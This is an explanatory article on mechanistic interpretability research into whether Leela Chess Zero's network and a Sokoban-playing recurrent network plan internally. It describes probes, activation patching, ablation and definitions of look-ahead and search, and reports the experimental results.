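# When Game-Playing Neural Networks Plan Internally: Evidence from Chess and Sokoban

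## The two networks, their games and the tools used to look inside them

A neural network that plays a board game takes a position as input and outputs a preference over the available moves. Strong chess programs usually pair such a network with a search program, which tries out moves and replies on its own copy of the board before choosing one. Some networks also play well without a search program, so researchers have asked whether they do part of its work internally. A network might use look-ahead, where it represents future moves internally and uses them to choose its current move, or pattern matching, where it chooses from features of the current board without representing what follows. Researchers have mostly studied two networks: the one inside Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, and a much smaller one that solves the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

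*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the question with a puzzle in which White has a single winning move. White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then slides a rook across to h4 and gives checkmate. The chess network picks the knight move after one pass over the position, without trying out the line on a board. Its layers may have computed the rook's arrival on h4 and used that to choose the knight move, or the training games may have contained so many knights jumping in near hemmed-in kings that the network only had to recognize the pattern. Both processes would produce the same move, so the evidence has to come from the network's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving the position and choosing a move.

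The puzzle also illustrates most of the chess terms used later. A move is one turn by one player, which chess players call a ply, so the 1st move is the knight's, the 2nd is Black's capture and the 3rd is the rook's. A square's name gives its column (a to h) and its row (1 to 8). A piece moves from its source square to its target square, and the three target squares here are g6, g6 again and h4. The principal variation is the best sequence of moves for both sides. A sacrifice gives up a piece for a later gain, as White does with the knight. A check is an attack on the king that the opponent must answer, and checkmate is a check the opponent cannot escape. A forcing move, such as a check, leaves few sensible replies, and a quiet move neither checks nor captures.

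### Leela

"Leela" here means the network on its own, run once per position. The version studied, T82-768x15x24h, is named for its dimensions. It uses vectors of 768 numbers and has 15 layers with 24 attention heads each. Jenner and colleagues report that it has 109 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports about 95 million for the same network.

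Leela is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A language model splits text into tokens, roughly word fragments, and keeps a vector for each. Leela keeps a vector for each of the board's 64 squares instead. In every layer, attention heads move information between squares. Each head computes a 64-by-64 table of weights that sets how much information each square receives from every other. Leela's 360 heads together compute about 1.5 million of these weights for a single position. After the attention heads in each layer, a small feed-forward network processes each square separately.

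Monroe and Chalmers (2024), who train networks for Leela Chess Zero, argue in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* that this layout suits chess better than the convolutional networks of earlier engines. Convolutions combine neighbouring squares, but a bishop or rook can act from one edge of the board to the other. In the input, each square's description also lists the piece on it and every square that some chess piece could reach from there in one move, so Leela did not have to learn how squares connect. For anyone studying the network, the main advantage is that the square-by-square design ties attention patterns and activations to particular places on the board, as Monroe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chessformer*. For example, an activation at h4 may hold information about h4.

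At the end of the network, the policy head turns the 64 final vectors into a choice of move. It computes two new vectors for each square, one for the square's role as a source (a) and one for its role as a target (b). The score, or logit, of a move from square s to square t is the product of the matching pair:

score(s → t) = a_s · b_t

A filter removes illegal moves, and a softmax converts the remaining scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides the result by the sum of these values over all legal moves. Pawn promotions need extra machinery. The score of the knight move in the puzzle depends directly on the final vectors of only two squares, the knight's own square and g6. If h4 affects that score, an earlier layer must have moved information from h4 to one of those two squares. A separate value head estimates the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

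Leela plays without search in these experiments, but search produced its training data. In the full engine the network guides a Monte Carlo tree search, which Sandmann and colleagues describe step by step. The search starts from the current position and walks down the tree of possible continuations, at each position following the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

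Here Q is the average evaluation of the positions searched so far below that move, P is the probability from the policy head, N is the number of times the search has already tried the move, and c sets the balance between the two terms. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once. The search then passes the result back up the path, flipping its sign at each move because the players alternate. Moves that lead to better evaluations get more visits, and the engine plays the most visited one. Training adjusts the policy head to match the share of visits each move received, and the value head to predict the result of the game.

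Jenner and colleagues report that the searches for the T82 version came from an earlier network, and that T82 learned from the stored results. Monroe and Chalmers report that the training games for later networks in the family came from a network of roughly 100 million parameters that searched 600 positions for each move. Training therefore pushes Leela to reproduce in one pass a conclusion that took hundreds of passes to reach. This is only a weak reason to suspect internal look-ahead, since learning enough patterns would also bring the network's output closer to the search's.

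Jenner and colleagues cite a bot on the chess site Lichess that used only the policy output of a slightly smaller Leela network. It reached ratings above 2600 in fast games, far above most amateurs but below the best humans. Sandmann and colleagues ran the T82 network as a bot and got ratings between about 2100 and 2300, depending on the time control. Their bot sampled its moves in the first five turns from the policy's probabilities, which may partly explain its lower ratings.

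The original Leela takes as input the current position and the seven before it. Jenner and colleagues wanted to test altered boards, which have no real history, so they trained the network a little further until it behaved the same with or without a history. This did not weaken its play. Sandmann and colleagues mostly used the original network.

### Sokoban and the DRC

In Sokoban, a single agent moves up, down, left or right on a walled grid and pushes boxes onto marked tiles called targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square forward if the square beyond it is free. The agent cannot pull boxes or push two at once. The game has no opponent and no randomness, so a complete solution worked out at the start would remain valid to the end.

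Sokoban is hard because some pushes cannot be undone. To push a box to the left, the agent must stand on its right. A box in a corner can never move again, because the two walls block two of the four possible pushes and occupy the squares where the agent would have to stand for the other two. Unless the corner is a target, the level is lost. A box against a straight outer wall can move along the wall but never away from it. A subtler mistake is to push a box onto a target where it blocks the only passage for the next box. With boards of any size, the puzzle is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

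The levels come from Boxoban, a collection that Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) generated with a computer program in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. Every level is a 10-by-10 grid with four boxes, four targets and a border of wall that leaves 8 by 8 squares to play on. The unfiltered set holds 900,000 training levels, 100,000 validation levels and 1,000 test levels, according to DeepMind's *boxoban levels* page. For the medium set, Guez and colleagues trained a small network that solved around 95% of the unfiltered levels, then generated new levels and kept those it failed to solve in ten attempts. For the hard set, they trained a stronger network on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels and kept 3,332 medium levels that it failed to solve in ten attempts. "Hard" therefore means hard for an earlier network of the same family, not necessarily for a person.

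Guez and colleagues also designed the network, the DRC (Deep Repeating ConvLSTM). It is built from recurrent layers, which keep a memory from one moment to the next. Each layer's memory has the shape of the board, with 32 numbers for every square. One of those numbers taken across all squares is called a channel. Each layer holds two such sets of numbers, a cell state and an output. The layer updates every square with the same small filter, which combines information from the square and its eight neighbours. DRC(3,3) stacks three of these layers and runs the stack three times for every step of the game. Each run is called a tick, and the last layer's output feeds the first layer at the next tick. The network therefore performs nine layers of computation in sequence before each action. Its memory carries over to the next game step, so it can continue work it has already begun. Because the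 filters reach only one square outward, each layer also receives a pooled summary of the whole board, which spreads information faster.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained the DRC(3,3) that later work studies most often. It has 1.29 million parameters, around one per cent of Leela's count, and about 0.8 million of them are in the final stage, which converts the memory into an action. They trained it for two billion game steps on the unfiltered training levels using an actor-critic method, a form of reinforcement learning in which the network estimates its future reward and training makes an action more likely when the outcome is better than the estimate. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later analysed the same network channel by channel.

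The reward is +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every step. Solving a four-box level in 40 steps without pushing a box off a target earns 4 + 10 − 4 = 10 points. Pushing a box onto a target earns its reward immediately, even if the box then blocks the rest of the level, so a network that always took the nearest reward would sometimes miss the 10 points for finishing. For *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps. Their step penalty was a tenth as large, at −0.01, and their agent could stand still, which the other network cannot do. Both differences affect how much reward an agent loses by delaying.

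The DRC's training is entirely model-free. The network has no simulator or search routine, and its designers gave it no component meant to act as either. By contrast, AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program and the template for Leela Chess Zero, searches using the exact rules of the game, and its successor MuZero searches using a learned model of the game. The DRC also did not learn from the output of a search, as Leela did. If it forms plans internally, it learned to do so from reward alone, perhaps helped by a memory laid out like the board.

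### Probes, patching and ablation

A probe is a simple model that predicts a given fact from a network's activations. To build one, researchers run the network on many positions, record its activations, and label each record with the fact. In Sokoban this might be the direction in which a box will next leave a certain square, which is known once the episode is over. They then fit one set of weights for each possible answer. The probe multiplies each set by the activations, sums the results, and picks the answer with the highest total. Researchers test it on positions not used in the fitting.

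On most squares of a Sokoban board no box will ever move again, so a probe that always answered "never" would be accurate but useless. Bush and colleagues therefore report a macro F1 score. For each possible answer, F1 combines how often the probe is right when it gives that answer with the share of true cases it finds. The macro version averages these scores with equal weight. A probe could also calculate the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. To guard against this, Bush and colleagues use very small probes, of 160 weights each, and comparison probes that receive only the raw board. Jenner and colleagues train comparison probes on a copy of Leela with random parameters.

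Even a good probe shows only that the information is present. A network that had merely recognised the knight pattern might carry some trace of the rook move that usually comes next, even if its output didn't depend on that trace. As Taufeeque and colleagues stress in the 2024 study, to show that a network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

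Activation patching is one such intervention, and it needs two versions of a position. Jenner and colleagues produced a few hundred variants of each puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. To find changes that spoil the tactic without looking important, they kept variants that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly affected a far weaker chess network with 390,000 parameters. They then ran Leela on the original board, replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered board, and let the remaining layers finish. If the winning move loses probability, later layers depended on information at that square and layer that differed between the two boards. Patching does not identify that information, and it cannot detect the role of information that the two boards share. A small effect is also only weak evidence that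 the replaced information is irrelevant, because another part of the network may hold the same information.

Ablation needs only one board. Researchers set part of the computation to zero and measure what the network can no longer do. The part can be as small as a single attention weight in Leela. In the DRC, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues zeroed a channel's stored value and let the network recompute it from the current board, which removes only what the channel had kept from earlier steps. The method's weakness is that zero may be a value the later layers never received in training, so performance can collapse for reasons unrelated to the part's normal job. Comparing ablations helps with this problem. Jenner and colleagues, for example, compared the damage from zeroing one attention weight with the damage from zeroing the other 4,095 in the same head.

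A more ambitious kind of intervention writes new content into the network. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues take the weights p of a probe and make the smallest change to the activations h that lifts the probe's score to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

If the intervention changes the probe's prediction from "left" to "up" and the box then goes up, the representation influences the agent's actions. The intervention strength, α, must be chosen carefully because a high value can make the agent act at random and a low one may have no effect.

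The usual measure of an intervention's effect on Leela is the log-odds reduction. A move with probability p has odds of p / (1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. In one of the patching experiments by Jenner and colleagues, the average reduction was 1.88. A reduction of that size takes a move with a probability of 50% from log-odds of 0 to −1.88, which corresponds to odds of e^(−1.88) ≈ 0.153 and a probability of 0.153 / 1.153, or about 13%. It takes a move from 90% to 58%, but from 99% only to 94%. A nearly certain move can therefore have its log-odds reduced a lot and still be the one Leela plays.

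## What would count as looking ahead, planning or searching

An intervention that sharply lowers the odds of Leela's move shows that the network relied on whatever the intervention removed. Whether that counts as planning depends on the definition, and some researchers define planning more strictly than others.

Guez and colleagues judged the DRC by its behaviour. It learned well from small sets of levels, did well on levels outside its training set, and solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move. They concluded that it showed many of the behavioural characteristics of planning, but noted that many definitions also require explicit deliberation with a model of the environment, which the DRC lacks. Bush and colleagues point out that complex learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. The later definitions therefore concern what happens inside the network.

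### The definitions

Look-ahead is the least demanding of the three. In *38.3*, an episode of the AI X-risk Research Podcast (Filan, 2024), Jenner said the chess team would have liked to find a clear search tree inside Leela but settled for a broader notion, in which the network represents future moves and uses them to choose its present one. These have to be specific moves, such as the rook's move to h4, not just a general type of move. The definition doesn't specify an algorithm. Leela might work back from a desirable checkmate to the move that prepares it, or start from several possible first moves and work out a good follow-up to each.

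For the chess team, search also involves comparing different lines of play. In the blog post accompanying the paper by Jenner and colleagues, Jenner describes a hypothetical network that would look ahead but arguably not search. It would work through a single promising line and, if that line turned out badly, fall back on a safe-looking move, without ever weighing one line against another. The team's experiments could not have shown search, because they used puzzles with one clearly best line and one clear reply by the opponent, which left only one future move to look for.

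For Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues drew finer distinctions in their 2024 study. They define a plan simply as a sequence of future actions. A network has a causally represented plan if a simple model m, such as a linear probe, can read the plan from the network's activations, and if changing the activations changes the plan to match. They write this as

a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k) for k > t

Here z_t is the network's activations at the current step t, s_k is a hypothetical state of the game at a later step k, and a_k is the agent's action in that state. The prediction condition requires the formula to hold on average over future steps. The causality condition requires it to still hold after researchers modify z_t, as in the earlier example of a box redirected from left to up.

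The formula includes the future state s_k, so the network does not have to store its plan as a list of actions for each time step. The DRC's plan is more like a map of arrows, where an arrow means "if a box is on this square, push it this way". Bush and colleagues also looked for such a list by training probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead from a layer's whole memory. These probes had 64 times as many weights as their square-by-square probes, but only slightly outperformed probes given just the raw board.

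This definition does not require the plan to be good or the network to have checked it. Bush and colleagues add a checking requirement to their definition, under which an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This is looser than the usual definition in reinforcement learning, in which the agent consults an explicit model of its environment, because it allows any method of predicting consequences. Evaluation is the hardest of these conditions to test, and Bush and colleagues rely mainly on examples in which the decoded plan follows an unworkable route and then changes.

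Their definition covers only planning at the moment of decision. It leaves out background planning, where an agent uses a model during training to learn a better policy. Leela's training resembles background planning because the network learned to imitate move preferences that a search program produced. However, this does not show whether the trained network plans when it chooses a move.

Taufeeque and colleagues use "search" only for a process that generates several plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. The plans can be partial, and the process can evaluate them using rules of thumb. This definition does not require an explicit representation of the goal, though some definitions of a learned optimizer do.

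The chess and Sokoban experiments also differ in what they show about causation. Jenner told Filan that subtracting a probe's direction from Leela's activations often spoils its play, but that other changes to the activations have similarly large effects. His team had no experiment in which writing a different future move into the activations made Leela play accordingly. Their other interventions disrupt Leela's use of future moves in very specific ways, which is good evidence of look-ahead. The causality condition for a plan is stricter because it requires the network to follow the plan after it has been rewritten.

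### Four hard cases

The definitions are easier to tell apart when applied to networks that nobody would build, or that exist only in part.

| Network | Look-ahead | Causally represented plan | Planning (Bush and colleagues) | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lookup table of perfect moves | No | No | No | No |
| Recognises a knight fork by its shape | No | No | No | No |
| Activations predict future moves, but nothing uses them | No | No, prediction only | No | No |
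| Refines one plan and never holds two | Yes | Yes | Yes, if predicted consequences drive the changes | No, unless it keeps the value of earlier versions |

Strong play alone is poor evidence of planning, because a lookup table listing the best move for every position would play perfect chess without planning. Each entry contains only the move for that position, although anyone could recover the rest of the game by making the move and looking up each new position in turn. Whoever compiled the table may have searched through every possible game, which would be background planning. Extra thinking time would not help the table, so it would fail one of the behavioural tests that the DRC passed.

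Jenner and colleagues illustrate a heuristic with the knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once and the opponent can usually save only one. The move is good because of the capture that follows, but a network could learn to play it from the arrangement of the three pieces alone, without representing the capture.

Learned patterns that span several moves are harder to distinguish from look-ahead. A comment under Jenner's post suggests that Leela may have learned such patterns. In its example, a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen is ready to reach the h-file. A network that had learned this pattern would need information about whether the rook can reach h4, so corrupting its activations at h4 could hurt its play even if it never calculated the line. The commenter contrasts this with a general algorithm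 that goes through the positions arising from predicted moves and assesses each one. The definition of look-ahead instead requires that some layer represent the rook's move to h4 as a future move and that later layers use this to choose the knight move, however the network learned to do so, rather than only combining facts about where the pieces stand now. Patching a single square cannot always show whether a network meets this definition, because the patch could hurt its play either way.

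Sokoban provides a partial example of a network that makes predictions it doesn't use. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained one probe to predict the direction in which the agent would leave each square, and another to do the same for boxes. The agent probe reached an F1 score of 72.3%, but using it to write a new direction into the activations changed the agent's action to match in only 7.1% of cases. The box probe scored 86.4%, and its edits worked in 49.3% of cases. Both probes predict fairly well, but only the box edits give strong evidence that the network uses the information the probe detects.

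An intervention can also have a weak effect because the probe is flawed. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) directly edited the channels that hold the agent's path, which changed the agent's action in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the earlier agent probe on a lenient measure that counted a change to any alternative direction. They argue that the probes had given weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. Similarly, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that probes could read information about the opponent's future moves in Leela, but patching gave no conclusive evidence that Leela used it.

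In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues described the DRC as close to the last network in the table, which refines a single plan. They saw its plan for a box change from one route to another, but did not find two plans present at once or any representation of how good each plan was. The levels that needed more thinking time also did not tend to be the ones where a standard search algorithm had to examine more positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search. In a 2025 study, they found two routes for the same box active at once, with the stronger suppressing the weaker, so the DRC no longer fits the single-plan description neatly.

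A network that holds only one plan at a time could still be searching. A chess program can examine lines one after another, as long as it stores the value of the best line so far. A network that only repairs its plan at each obstacle, and stores nothing about the version it replaced, cannot compare plans this way. It may still satisfy Bush and colleagues' conditions, since discovering that a route is blocked is a way of evaluating it.

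### What "it did not plan here" can mean

All these definitions apply to a network on a particular board. Planning is input-dependent if how much the network plans, or relies on planning, varies from board to board. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and Cruz found that the importance of future moves varies greatly with the type of position. In the interview with Filan, Jenner said that small interventions often cut the probability of Leela's preferred move from 50% or 60% to around 10%, but had no effect on some puzzles. An average over many boards can hide this variation, because a moderate average effect could come from a network that always looks ahead a little, or from one that relies on looking ahead heavily in half the positions and not at all in the rest.

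Researchers may find no sign of planning on a board for any of four reasons. The puzzle from the previous section, where White moves the knight to g6 and then mates with the rook on h4, can illustrate them.

The mechanism may have been inactive, in which case Leela's activations would contain nothing about the rook's move. A probe that works on other puzzles would fail on this one, and blocking the pathways that usually carry such information would make no difference. A failed probe alone would not show that the mechanism was inactive, because the information might be present in a form the probe cannot read. Jenner guessed in the same interview that look-ahead is always happening to some extent, because networks probably cannot easily switch off a circuit for only some inputs.

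The mechanism may have been active but not needed. A probe would then find the rook move, but removing that information would not change Leela's choice of the knight move, because a rule of thumb about the trapped king was enough to select it. The result would be the same if the network never used the information. Researchers could distinguish these cases by weakening the rule of thumb, or by altering the board slightly so that the rule favours a different move from the one the future line supports. If removing the rook-move information then changes Leela's choice, the network can use that information, which was probably available as a backup on the original board.

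A network may also find a move by looking ahead but not choose it in its final output. To detect this, researchers have to read the network's preferred move after each layer, not just the last. Sandmann and colleagues did this and found puzzles where the correct move ranks first at an intermediate layer but not at the final one. An intermediate layer could favor the correct move by chance, so they needed interventions to show that its preference depended on future moves.

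Finally, the board may require a longer plan than the mechanism can handle, in which case failures should appear as the required plan gets longer. Taufeeque and colleagues tested an adapted version of the DRC on simple but long zig-zag levels. It solved every level up to 15 squares wide and failed on wider ones, however much thinking time it had. In chess, Cruz's probes became less accurate for more distant moves, and the 7th move appeared to be near Leela's limit.

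Giving a network extra time shows whether it fails because of a fixed limit of this kind or because it has not finished planning. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the nearer box onto its target blocks the corridor and loses the level. Their agent solved none of these levels when it had to act at once. They also tested it with thinking steps, in which the network keeps running while the agent stands still. It then solved the vast majority, so the mechanism could handle most of these levels but needed more time before the first move.

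Only some of these failures are visible in a network's moves. A network can choose the right move when its look-ahead is inactive or unnecessary, but it will more often make a mistake when it discards an answer it has found or when the board is beyond its range. The number of puzzles a network solves therefore doesn't measure how often it plans.

### Whether planning and pattern matching exclude each other

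Leela computes its move from the current board in a fixed number of layers, so in a loose sense every move it makes is pattern matching. The term is useful only if it also means that the network does not represent what happens after the move. Under that definition, pattern matching and look-ahead are rival explanations of how a network made a particular choice. A network that looks ahead can still use learned patterns, because a step in a plan can itself be one.

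In their 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found small filters in the DRC that extend a planned path one square at a time. One of them in effect applies the rule "if a box's path crosses this square heading right, continue it into the next square on the right". Other filters turn the path, and walls contribute negative values that stop it. Each filter responds to a local pattern, but that pattern lies partly in the network's own memory, in a stretch of path that no box has yet taken. Repeating the step can produce a route that never occurred in training. Taufeeque and colleagues regard these filters as part of a learned model of how actions change the board.

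The full Leela Chess Zero engine similarly relies on the network's learned preferences at every step of its search, but it is still a search program.

A large collection of separate patterns is still a serious alternative explanation, especially for Leela. Jenner and colleagues cite evidence that networks of its general type tend to add up the results of many shallow computations. Sandmann and colleagues cite work showing that neural networks can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a general method. The two explanations predict different mistakes. A collection of patterns should fail on boards that none of them fits, even if the solution is short, while a repeated step should handle unfamiliar boards until the path becomes too long.

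The DRC applies the same filters at every tick, so it can repeat a step it has learned as often as time allows. Each of Leela's 15 layers has its own parameters, so Leela would have to learn a repeated step separately in each layer that uses it. This makes a look-ahead of a few moves more plausible for Leela than an open-ended one.

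## Evidence that Leela represents and uses future chess moves

Leela's policy head scores a move from the vectors at its source and target squares, and Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers also store information about a future move on the squares it involves. If so, in the puzzle where White plays the knight to g6 and then mates with the rook on h4, Leela should store information about the rook's move on its starting square, d4, or its target square, h4, while still choosing the knight move. The team tested this by swapping activations between boards, cutting connections between squares, and training a probe to identify the rook's move.

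### Choosing the puzzles and the altered boards

The team started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, which generates them automatically from games between people. In each puzzle, one player has an advantage that only one move preserves. Lichess also supplies each puzzle's principal variation, and the team used puzzles where it was at least three moves long.

A strong network could solve many of these puzzles by recognising a familiar pattern, so the team used the 390,000-parameter network as a filter. They discarded a puzzle if this weak network gave more than 10% probability to any move the solver has to find (in the example, the knight move or the rook move). Leela had to give each of those moves at least 50%, because if it fails a puzzle, it may be representing any of many wrong lines, and researchers would not know which to look for. The weak network also had to give at least 50% to the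 opponent's reply, so that there was a single future move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5% of the original set.

The filter favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece that just moved there. In the original set, the share was 47%.

In the blog post on the study by Jenner and colleagues, Jenner recalls that early experiments on ordinary tactical puzzles gave noisy results and often small effects. The results became cleaner as soon as the team discarded puzzles that the weak network could solve. The team set the exact thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them to the results, but they decided to filter this way only after seeing the noisy results. The filter uses the two networks' outputs, not Leela's internal activations, so it does not directly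 select for the effects the team later measured. It does limit the findings to positions that Leela solves and the weak network does not.

Each altered board for patching differed from its puzzle by one pawn or piece. The change had to spoil the winning move for Leela while lowering that move's log-odds in the weak network by no more than 0.2. The team also rejected changes that made the position clearly better for the player to move. If a change let that player capture a queen, for example, Leela would abandon the knight move for a reason unrelated to the original tactic. Of the remaining changes, the team chose the one that least affected the weak network's probabilities across all moves.

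In the example, the altered square is h6, which lies between h4 and Black's king on h8. A piece on h6 blocks the rook's check, so the knight sacrifice no longer leads to mate, though the rest of the board is the same. The team had also tried patching in activations from a randomly chosen puzzle, but the two boards differed so much that many parts of the network seemed important, which did little to locate the relevant information.

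### The rook's future square

The team patched the activations of one square in one layer at a time. In the example, the most important square changes from layer to layer. In the early layers it is h6, because only the input at h6 differs between the two boards, so replacing its activations is close to giving Leela the altered board. In the late layers it is g6, because the policy head computes the knight move's score partly from that square's activations. Both effects follow from Leela's design, but nothing in the design requires the most important square in the middle layers to be h4, which is empty and is neither the start nor the end of the knight move.

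The same pattern held on average across the dataset. At layer 10, patching the 3rd move's target square lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88. For comparison, the team took the largest effect among 61 other squares in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the 1st move's target. These maximums averaged 0.55, a reduction that would take a move only from 50% to 37%. The comparison is strict because the principal variation fixes the 3rd move's target in advance, while the competing square is whichever of the 61 had the largest effect in that puzzle.

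An appendix repeats the causal experiments with the value head, using the log-odds of a win instead of those of the correct move, with similar results. The value head combines information from all 64 squares, so the importance of the 3rd move's target square does not depend on the policy head reading only two squares. However, the two heads share Leela's 15 layers, so these results are not independent evidence because they measure the same computation.

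Since only h6 differs in the input, an effect at h4 means that earlier layers carried information from h6 to h4 and that later layers depended on it there. The activations at h4 might represent that a rook landing there would give mate, or they might represent something simpler about the present board, such as whether the squares between h4 and the king are empty. In the interview with Filan, Jenner agreed that the interventions need some interpretation before they count as evidence of look-ahead. But he thought it unlikely that the target of the player's next move would stand out so strongly if these squares mattered only for general reasons.

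The averages also include puzzles where patching had no effect. The team examined some by hand and could explain many of them, but Jenner conceded that the explanations might not convince readers.

### Heads that connect the two moves

If information at h4 influences the knight move, some attention head has to carry it towards the squares Leela uses to score that move. To find such a head, the team patched the output of each of Leela's 360 heads in turn. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other.

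In each attention head, every square has a query vector and a key vector. The weight on information flowing from h4 to g6 depends largely on how well the query at g6 matches the key at h4. In 29.8% of puzzles, the weight from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's target square was the largest of the 4,096 weights in head L12H12. In over a tenth of puzzles, setting this single weight to zero cut the correct move's log-odds by more than 1.5, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

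Jenner and colleagues describe this head as moving information "backward in time" because it carries information from the square of a later move to the square of an earlier one. The timing agrees with the patching results, in which the 3rd move's target square matters most around layers 10 and 11 and the 1st move's target square dominates after layer 12.

Removing this one weight, out of about 1.5 million attention weights, can have a remarkably large effect, but in most puzzles the effect was less than 1.5. The information probably also travels by other routes, and the team notes that other heads may do the same job. L12H12 may also have a different function in some positions, since its other 4,095 weights together mattered more than this one when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move.

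The team also looked for heads that work in the other direction, from a future move to its consequences. Many of Leela's heads have attention patterns that closely resemble the legal moves of one type of piece. In a "knight head", for instance, each square exchanges information mainly with the squares a knight's move away. The team identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads by inspecting attention patterns on sample boards. These heads are spread fairly evenly through the layers. The team found at most a handful of queen heads and suspects that Leela handles queens mostly by combining rook and bishop heads.

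Rook heads would be a natural way for Leela to work out what a rook on h4 would do, because they connect h4 to every square the rook would attack. To test whether Leela uses them this way, the team zeroed the weights that carry information out of the 3rd move's target square, but only in the heads that match the piece making that move. For the rook's move to h4, this blocks all information leaving h4 through the rook heads, except to d4, where the rook starts. Leela can still connect the rook with its destination, but it loses the link from h4 to the other squares the rook would attack.

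The team ran this test only on puzzles with more than three moves in the principal variation, so that there were still consequences to work out after the third move. This excludes the example, which ends with the rook's checkmate. In 60% of these longer puzzles, the log-odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the same square in heads for other piece types, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

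The 60% is not directly comparable with the 10% for L12H12. The two experiments use different sets of puzzles, and this test removes roughly 1,800 weights for a rook move (63 in each of 29 heads) instead of one. The controls are more informative than the size of the effect. When Leela chooses its 1st move, the piece has usually not yet reached the 3rd move's target square, yet the important connections from that square are the ones that match this piece. A network that represented only where the pieces stand now would be unlikely to depend on those connections. But a learned pattern that included "a rook could attack the king from here" would also depend on them, so this result alone does not rule out a pattern that spans several moves.

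### Reading the rook's move from the activations

The interventions show that Leela needs the information at h4, but not that this information identifies the rook's move. For that the team trained a probe, and they took its form from L12H12. The query-key part of that head's attention score for h4 and g6 is

score = (K h_h4) · (Q h_g6)

Here h_h4 and h_g6 are the 768-number vectors at the two squares after layer 11. Q and K are learned matrices that each turn 768 numbers into 32. When this score is high, the head passes information from h4 to g6. The head therefore already does something close to the probe's task, since it often picks out the square of the 3rd move given the square of the 1st.

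The team could have used the head's own scores as predictions, but Leela's training did not optimise them for that purpose. Instead they trained two new matrices of the same shape, U and V:

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of [(U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c]

In this formula, t₁ and t₃ are the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves, y is any of the 64 squares, and c is a learned bias. In the example, the probe compares the vector at g6 with the vector at every square on the board. If h4 scores highest, the probe has correctly predicted where the rook will go. The probe is called bilinear because the score is linear in each vector when the other is held fixed.

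A similar probe then finds the square the piece comes from:

Pr(s₃ = y | t₃) = softmax over y of [(U′ h_y) · (V′ h_t₃) + c′]

The team trained this second probe with the true target square. In use, it receives the target that the first probe predicted.

Copying the form of an attention score also limits what the probe can compute. Before the softmax, each candidate's score depends on the vectors at only two squares, so the probe cannot trace the rook's path or check whether a black piece guards h4 unless Leela has already moved that information to one of those squares. The probe also omits a term in Leela's real attention scores that is computed from the whole board.

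The team trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy on the 3rd move's target square mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. Probes trained on a copy of Leela with random parameters reached only 15%. Random guessing among the 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, so even the random copy retains some useful information, presumably about where the pieces stand.

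That comparison matters because U and V together contain about 49,000 weights, compared with 160 in the Sokoban probes of Bush and colleagues. It shows that the probe cannot solve most of the puzzles from a scrambled description of the board. But the probe might still combine facts that Leela computed for other purposes, so the comparison doesn't show that Leela represents the rook's move as a move. The high accuracy also depends on the dataset, in which Leela always finds the correct line and the opponent's reply is predictable. Jenner told Filan that the probe alone would have been suggestive but hard to interpret.

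The case for look-ahead is strong because experiments with different weaknesses find that the same squares matter. The probe shows that Leela's activations contain information about the 3rd move's destination square. Patching and ablation show that Leela's choice of 1st move depends on information at that square and on the path that carries it to the 1st move's square. Heuristics could explain each result separately, but it is harder to find one that explains why the effects are specific to the future square, to the type of piece that will move there, and to a single connection between the two moves.

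### Replication with the original network

Sandmann and colleagues repeated these analyses as a baseline for their study of puzzles that Leela solves in an intermediate layer but gets wrong in its final output. Jenner and colleagues had used a version of Leela retrained to ignore earlier positions in the game. The replication used the original network with the full game history, so it tests whether the retraining had produced the results.

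Applying the earlier selection procedure to this network gave 23,601 solved puzzles. The replication reports that the weak network had to give less than 5% probability to the first move and more than 70% to the opponent's reply, while the original paper reports thresholds of 10% and 50%. The team found an altered board that met the conditions for 20,670 of the puzzles. They then removed puzzles in which the squares they wanted to compare overlapped, for example because the altered square was also the target of a move in the principal variation. This left 12,080 puzzles for patching.

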